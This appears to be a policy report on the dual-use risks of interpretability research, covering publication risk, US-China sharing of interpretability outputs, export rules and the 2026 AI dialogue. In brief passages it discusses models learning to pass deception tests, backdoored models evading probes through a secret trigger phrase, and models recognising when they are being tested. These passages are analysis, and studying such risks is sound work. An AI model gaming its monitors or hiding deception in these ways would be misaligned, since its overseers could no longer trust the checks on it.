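Some researchers in 2023 thought interpretability was too weak to be dangerous. Lucius agreed that it was weak, but said this also made it too weak to help much with safety. He guessed that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected such knowledge to bring massive capability gains, because people had found current architectures mostly by guesswork and were probably nowhere near the best possible design. A commenter who wrote that "it's all one tech tree" made the same case.

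If this is right, a method good enough to make AI safe would never be safe to publish. But safety may not always require such deep understanding. A probe can detect a warning sign without anyone knowing how the model produces it, and detecting it doesn't show how to build a better model. Casper observed in 2023 that techniques for making networks more interpretable tend to make them perform worse. OpenAI's sparse models, which are inefficient, are a more recent example. Today's methods can therefore, to some extent, help researchers make models safer without showing them how to build better ones, though a complete understanding of a model might do both.

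A proposal from 2026 brings them closer together. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a plan to use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each training example. Suppose the training text solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would make the model better at maths and also teach it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire estimates how much a training update would affect each SAE feature. With *T* tokens, where *z* is the feature's strength, *w* its direction and *g* the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the activation would alter the error fastest), the estimate for feature *i* is

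$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}\,\bigl(w_i^{\top} g_t\bigr).$$

A developer could read the labels of the most affected features, keep the maths and reject the pirate speech. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the update doesn't work, because the model still learns the style in another way. Goodfire writes that other algorithms avoid this problem.

Goodfire expects the same approach to help align models and to let them learn from fewer examples. If it works, one method would improve both safety and efficiency, which would be good evidence for the single tech tree. So far this is mostly a forecast by a company that would profit from it, and Goodfire concedes that its current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours.

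Goodfire's reasoning also resembles a 2023 prediction that tinkering with architectures would cost more as models grew, which might lead developers to look for ideas in interpretability. Others had made this point to a commenter on Soares's post, who doubted that interpretability would help capabilities because most progress seemed to come from scale and from such tinkering. Goodfire now calls training "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket" and offers interpretability as a way to improve the odds.

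### Researchers who want better models

In 2023, a commenter on the April post answered people worried about publishing by arguing that researchers who aren't trying to make training more effective are unlikely to do so by accident, because it is hard even for those who try. Nanda wanted a field that valued understanding, and wrote that he would be sad if making models better were the high-status thing to do.

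That argument no longer covers the whole field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) urges his colleagues to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and to "diversify away from AI safety". He argues that interpretability already has a long list of such wins, including H3, steering methods, register tokens (extra tokens that improve image models), and the informal analysis behind attention sinks and better ways of encoding a token's position. The list would be shorter under a narrower definition of interpretability, and engineers looking for better performance made some of these discoveries.

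Potts is much less positive about safety. He cites the time GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without finding a circuit responsible. If he is right about both safety and performance, the balance the April post asked researchers to weigh has shifted against publishing. But controlled comparisons have found few clear gains in performance, and none on a frontier model, so the shift may be small.

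### How good the tools became

In his second premise, Soares assumes that interpretability might eventually produce a deep understanding of AI systems. Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has become less hopeful about this. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, he described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer expected to reverse-engineer models completely and saw the field as one useful safety tool among many. He also said he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called simple and boring but effective.

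Nanda's team then changed its research plans. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The team now prefers problems it can test on current models and connect to a specific safety goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) urges more researchers in companies and universities to do the same.

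DeepMind's shift to narrower work makes the danger that Soares described seem more distant, at least from this team. Probes are among the methods that the April post rated as lower risk, and a team that isn't seeking a complete theory of neural networks is less likely to find one that transforms their design. The shift also resembles a commenter's advice in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* to study models' values and other safety questions directly, because broad exploration would mostly turn up ways to improve capabilities. Another commenter replied that broad research is more likely to solve problems nobody knew existed. DeepMind's team seems to have chosen narrower work because it is more effective, with the reduced risk as a side benefit.

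### Which findings secrecy could protect

A competitor can do little with a finding about how one model does one task. Most of Potts's examples, such as induction heads and attention sinks, recur across models. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for general findings, but these are also the hardest to keep secret, because other researchers can often make the same discovery on an open-weight model. A developer that withheld one might gain some time, but could not know how much.

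### Recognising harm before publication

Releasing work in stages helps only if someone can tell which results are dangerous. One commenter on the April post expected that people would often learn this only years later, once the field had worked out every use for an insight.

The April post's criteria have had a mixed record since then. They would have flagged induction heads, a basic mechanism in transformers, but also research that has done no obvious harm. The post gave superposition as an example, saying that a breakthrough in understanding it might make transformers ten times cheaper to run or train. A footnote added that a solution based on sparse coding was less likely to have this effect. SAEs, a form of sparse coding, became popular soon afterwards, and nobody has published a saving of that size from them, which is consistent with the footnote so far. But a cautious reviewer who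 read only the main text might have held SAEs back.

Reviewers who screened findings before publication would probably raise many false alarms, because few findings have a large effect. Suppose 2 in every 100 findings would seriously help capabilities, and reviewers catch 80% of those but also flag 20% of the harmless ones. They would hold back about 21 findings, fewer than 2 of them dangerous. Screening could still be worthwhile if one dangerous finding did enough damage, and false alarms would do less harm if reviewers only delayed the work while they examined it. But good reviewers would need to know how engineers improve models, and people with that knowledge often work for the companies that could use the findings.

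The April post also gave a reason for secrecy unrelated to capabilities. If researchers publish tests for deception, developers might train their models to pass them, and the tests would no longer be the independent check that Amodei wants to preserve. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a forum discussion of Goodfire's plan, raises the same concern. One participant gave a qualified defence of training on interpretability, arguing that some AI algorithms might safely connect it to a reward.

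Goodfire reports that a probe for detecting invented facts still worked after the company used it to reward a model over billions of tokens of training. The company ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter. Goodfire also suggests using one set of techniques for training and another for testing. That would work only if the second set were kept out of training, so an outside auditor might reasonably keep some of its detectors private even if they revealed nothing about how to build a better model.

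## Which outputs could be shared with a rival at low risk

Three policy analyses from 2024 and 2025 examine what Americans can discuss with Chinese counterparts about AI safety without giving away something their government or a developer wants to protect. This question is narrower than the one researchers debated in 2023 about publishing. None of the analyses covers interpretability in detail, but their distinctions can be applied to its outputs.

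### Spreading know-how and revealing capability

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes two ways that track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between private citizens of different countries, could do harm. The first is proliferation, which means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities. Sharing a recipe for cheaper training would count, even if it gave no hint of what the developer had built with it. The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's systems already are. An example would be mentioning that an unreleased model can find software flaws on its own, which wouldn't help anyone build such a model.

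A developer can avoid most disclosure by waiting until a model is public before sharing work on it, because anyone can then test the model. Waiting does less to prevent proliferation, since others can still use a method after the model comes out.

Disclosure can also be indirect. Guest and Williams point out that people who hear that a developer has started testing for a particular danger may infer, rightly or wrongly, that its models could pose that danger. Similarly, if a developer shared a probe for detecting plans to attack computer networks before it released the model, a rival could suspect, without running the probe, that the developer had seen such plans.

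Guest and Williams say a government might object to disclosure because a rival that learned of its strength in AI cyber defence could invest in better attacks or compete in some other way, and one that learned of a weakness could target it. They are less sure whether disclosure makes countries race harder. Learning the truth might lead a country to slow down if it had overestimated its rival, or speed up if it had underestimated it. They cite two formal models. More disclosure increases the danger in one, but in the other it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

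They also warn that explaining how a developer audits its models for misuse might reveal key facts about the models' architecture or training data. Interpretability work probably carries more of this risk than most safety work, because its tools attach to particular parts of a model. A developer can describe a set of test questions without mentioning layers, but would find it difficult to describe a transcoder that way.

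Guest and Williams recommend three technical topics as lower risk: keeping AI systems safe when they interact, stopping them from seeking power, and detecting anomalous behaviour. They do not include interpretability, and they write in a footnote that safety-motivated interpretability research "seems to have contributed to advances on increasing context length", citing the Hyena paper. But interpretability overlaps with anomaly detection. For example, a probe that detects when a backdoored model has been triggered is an interpretability tool whose purpose is to detect an anomaly. Some, but not all, interpretability work would therefore pass their test for low risk.

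### Safety research and a shortage of chips

RAND, an American policy research organisation, is more cautious in its commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss matters such as risk management and incident reporting. It thinks Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which China's three existing AI regulations all required in some form.

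RAND's main concern is that many safety techniques also make AI more useful. Developers can use human ratings to train a model to respect freedom and equality, or to promote Communist Party ideology. Engineers can turn a test of hacking ability into training material for hacking. RAND uses interpretability as an example of a less direct route, in which a safety finding later leads to a capability gain. RAND says interpretability discoveries have "in a few cases" inspired more efficient architectures. Developers with fewer resources, including Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips, can build such systems more easily, but the systems are no safer.

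The history of H3 supports this claim, although engineers might have found the same design without interpretability. Hyena belongs to the same line of research, so RAND may be relying on much the same evidence as Guest and Williams, in which case their agreement adds little support for the claim.

RAND partly accepts the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. In interpretability, the lead would probably be shortest for general mechanisms, which others can find in open-weight models.

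RAND also worries that better safety could encourage riskier use, as good brakes might encourage someone to drive faster. A military that trusted its AI more might use it in more dangerous places. If that trust came from interpretability, it might also be misplaced, because today's tools miss important computations. A commander who relied on a deception probe could approve a system they would otherwise have kept out of service. Anyone who shares such a probe with a rival should therefore also share its failure rate.

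### Four risks of working together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a more detailed framework. They identify four risks, each of which has a counterpart in interpretability:

- Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere. An interpretability finding that led to a cheaper architecture would do this.
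- It could help a rival catch up with the leader. This would happen if a developer gave the same finding to one foreign competitor and nobody else.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. Features from a model trained for an intelligence agency might do so.
- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. For example, a rival could supply a probe that detects deception except when a secret phrase is present.

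The first two risks depend on how a developer shares its work. A developer that publishes an efficiency method helps its domestic competitors as well as its foreign ones. Sharing the method privately with a foreign partner benefits fewer people but may change the balance between the two countries more.

Bucknall and colleagues apply their framework to verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the others. They do not apply the framework to interpretability, but their account of verification is relevant to it. Checking a claim that a model was trained on a particular dataset is verification, whereas working out what data it was trained on is assessment. Verification can be limited to facts that both sides already know. Most interpretability research is closer to assessment,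 because researchers look inside a model without knowing what they will find. Using a probe to answer one agreed question is closer to verification, and a developer can more easily predict what it will reveal.

A ban on all cooperation would interrupt a lot of existing work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety research, although most of that research has no foreign co-authors.

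### The precedent of nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did so because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. RAND refers to these devices, as do Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on a 2024 article by Jeffrey Ding and add that early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

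Developers can share general interpretability methods without revealing how their own models work. For example, a researcher can explain a sparse autoencoder in a page of equations without mentioning any particular model. A transcoder trained on a closed model, however, can reveal how that model works. This supports sharing a tool's design while keeping private any version trained on a secret model.

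The comparison is weaker on the benefits. Unlike a lock, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, interpretability can sometimes make a model cheaper to run. Engineers can test whether a lock blocks detonation, but nobody can yet show with similar confidence that a probe will catch a deceptive model. The United States therefore can't be as sure that it would be safer if China used such a probe.

The United States did not extend the arrangement to China or Pakistan. RAND thinks a lack of earlier contact between experts was an obstacle, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American policymakers also feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at a higher state of readiness. RAND concludes that some contact with Chinese experts now could make cooperation possible later. Shared work on an open-weight model would be one fairly safe way to build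 such contact, although RAND itself prefers nontechnical subjects.

### A ranking of interpretability outputs

The table ranks the outputs from lowest risk to highest, assuming that a developer publishes each one unaltered. The ranking is this report's own, and none of the three analyses contains a similar one. The first four rating columns show what a rival would gain or learn, and the fifth shows how much the output would help someone misuse a model.

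| Output | Architecture | Training data | Efficiency | Capability level | Misuse | Can release be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General methods and code | none | none | low | very low | low | no |
| 2. Artefacts of open-weight models | nothing new | low | low | nothing new | low | no |
| 3. Feature labels or graphs from a closed model | low | low to medium | low | low | low | no, but they go out of date |
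| 4. Probes and SAE weights of a closed model | high | low | low | low to medium | low | no, but they go out of date |
| 5. Efficiency findings | low | none | potentially high | low | low | no |
| 6. Findings that weaken safeguards | none | none | none | low | high | no, but developers can repair closed models |

General methods come first because they describe a technique rather than a developer's model. Their efficiency rating is low rather than zero because a method for finding important weights can also guide compression. Publishing a method also shows that the developer can inspect its models that way, but reveals very little about what the models can do.

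Artefacts of open-weight models are almost as safe to share. Recipients can already examine the architecture and test the model, so they mainly save the computation needed to produce the artefacts. The risk of exposing training data is higher if the developer finetuned the model for a single sensitive purpose or illustrates the features with private text. Labelled features might also help someone change a downloaded model's behaviour faster, but that person could usually finetune the model instead.

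Labels and graphs from a closed model rank third. They reveal little about its architecture, but the excerpts shown with the labels could come from private training data, which is the greater concern. A graph published before the model's release could also reveal an ability that competitors cannot yet test.

SAE weights and probes have a high architecture rating because they reveal a closed model's exact width, but they rank only fourth in risk because the width is of little use to a competitor. A probe's label can also hint at what the developer is worried about. Transcoders would rank above SAEs because they also approximate part of the model's computation.

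Efficiency findings differ from everything above them in the table because a rival can apply them to its own models. Their rating is only "potentially high" because the published gains are still modest and nobody has demonstrated one on a frontier model. But a large efficiency gain would help a company short of chips far more than knowing the width of any closed model.

Findings that weaken safeguards rank last because third parties could misuse them. A rival state gains little from them, so a government concerned only about its rival would swap the last two rows.

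Private sharing would also change the ranking. If an American researcher found a weakness in a Chinese open-weight model and told only its developer, the developer could strengthen its next release without the method reaching everyone else. People in many countries, including the United States, download Chinese models, so Americans would benefit too. Efficiency findings are poorly suited to private sharing with a rival, because the rival would gain an advantage that other competitors lacked.

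### Arrangements that reduce the risk

**Joint work on open-weight models** is low-risk because neither side has to reveal anything about its closed models. Researchers from two countries can download the same model, study it together and check each other's results. Each side can later apply the methods to its closed models privately. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in cryptography, where countries developed international standards together and kept their own secure implementations. The SAEs that Google and Alibaba have released already make some of this possible without a formal agreement.

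Joint work still carries some risk. The partners could discover a more efficient architecture, so they might agree in advance to study something narrow, such as detecting backdoors. They should also be wary of files they receive from each other. If each side trained its own probe, the partners could check the examples on which the probes disagreed for an error or a trick. They still couldn't study problems that appear only in the largest closed models.

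**Remote experiments.** A developer could run outsiders' experiments on its closed model and send back only the results. For example, a researcher might supply 1,000 labelled sentences, and the developer would train a probe on the model's activations and return the probe's accuracy. That figure would show whether the model represents the labelled property without revealing the model's width.

The developer would have to limit the results carefully. Suppose it returned a table of similarities between the activations for every pair of prompts. If the columns of a matrix *H* are the *n* activations, each of length *d*, the table is

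$$G = H^{\top}H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(G) \le d.$$

A researcher with more than *d* varied prompts could find the width by counting the independent columns of *G*, much as Carlini and colleagues did with logits. For a width of 4,096, this would take more than 8 million distinct similarities, so a limit on the number of prompts would prevent it. A table for 1,000 prompts would show only that the width is at least about 1,000. Returning the activations themselves would reveal the width immediately, and a rival could also use them to train its own model. The developer should also offer only a fixed set of experiments, because a researcher allowed to run any code could print the model's dimensions.

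Bucknall and colleagues mention a similar arrangement, the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A remote service could likewise set in advance which questions are permitted and how precise the answers will be. Researchers may also want to keep their test prompts hidden from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure systems that keep such data private.

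A developer can also withdraw remote access, whereas it can't take back files it has released. The rival keeps whatever it has learned by then but gets nothing more. However, a hostile partner could use its access to attack the developer's systems, which is the last of Bucknall and colleagues' four risks.

**Delay.** Delay protects a general finding less well than it protects facts about an unreleased model, because others may discover the finding in the meantime. Suppose a rival is equally likely to make the discovery in any month, with an average wait of *m* months. If the developer holds the finding back for *D* months, the average time it keeps the finding from the rival is

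$$m\left(1 - e^{-D/m}\right).$$

A six-month delay gains about 4.7 months if someone else would take 12 months on average to make the same finding, but only 2.6 months if they would take three. In either case, safety researchers elsewhere might lose up to six months. A delay therefore makes most sense for a finding that would help a rival a lot and that few other people are likely to make.

A developer can redact an artefact before sharing it by hiding layer numbers, illustrating features with public text, or shortening feature vectors so that they no longer show the model's width. This works for artefacts because their sensitive details are separate from the useful ones, but not for an efficiency finding, which a reader can use once they understand the idea.

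### Publication and private transfer under US export rules

American export law can make private sharing harder than publication. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover software and technical information as well as goods. In 2025, they excluded information that anyone could freely obtain, such as a published paper or a file on a public website, but they did not exclude private transfers. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national counted as an export to that person's country, even if both people were in the same American office. The transfer required a licence only if the rules restricted that technology, country or recipient.

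Posting an SAE online might therefore be legally simpler for a developer than sending it to one laboratory in Beijing, even though posting reaches far more people. The private research network that Soares proposed could face the same legal difficulty if it had foreign members.

Bucknall and colleagues report that academics may already have to check their partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which lists controlled items. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations on technical standards.

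The rules may have changed since 2025. In November 2026, Washington stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to the technology behind AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Anyone planning a private transfer would need to check the current regulations, including whether they treat model weights or files derived from them as controlled technology.

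### The US-China dialogue in November 2026

Interpretability is not among the topics in two previews of the November 2026 talks on AI between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists hacking, bioweapons, out-of-control agents, military use and mass surveillance. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expects the two sides to discuss how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how to involve other countries. The two governments set up the dialogue in September to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round that month. The second was set for 27 November, as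 the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. On 24 November, a commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

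Interpretability could still come up in broader discussions. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which could include examining their activations. Siddiqui and colleagues also found common ground in 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, including concern about algorithmic transparency and reliability. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and some of the concern about transparency relates to what users know, which a developer can address without examining a model's internals. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation.

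Interpretability might eventually have a more specific use in the incident channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A developer could examine the agents' activations for signs of what they were trying to do and send the findings through the channel. But the other government would have little reason to believe the findings unless the two sides had already tested the method together on a model both could inspect.
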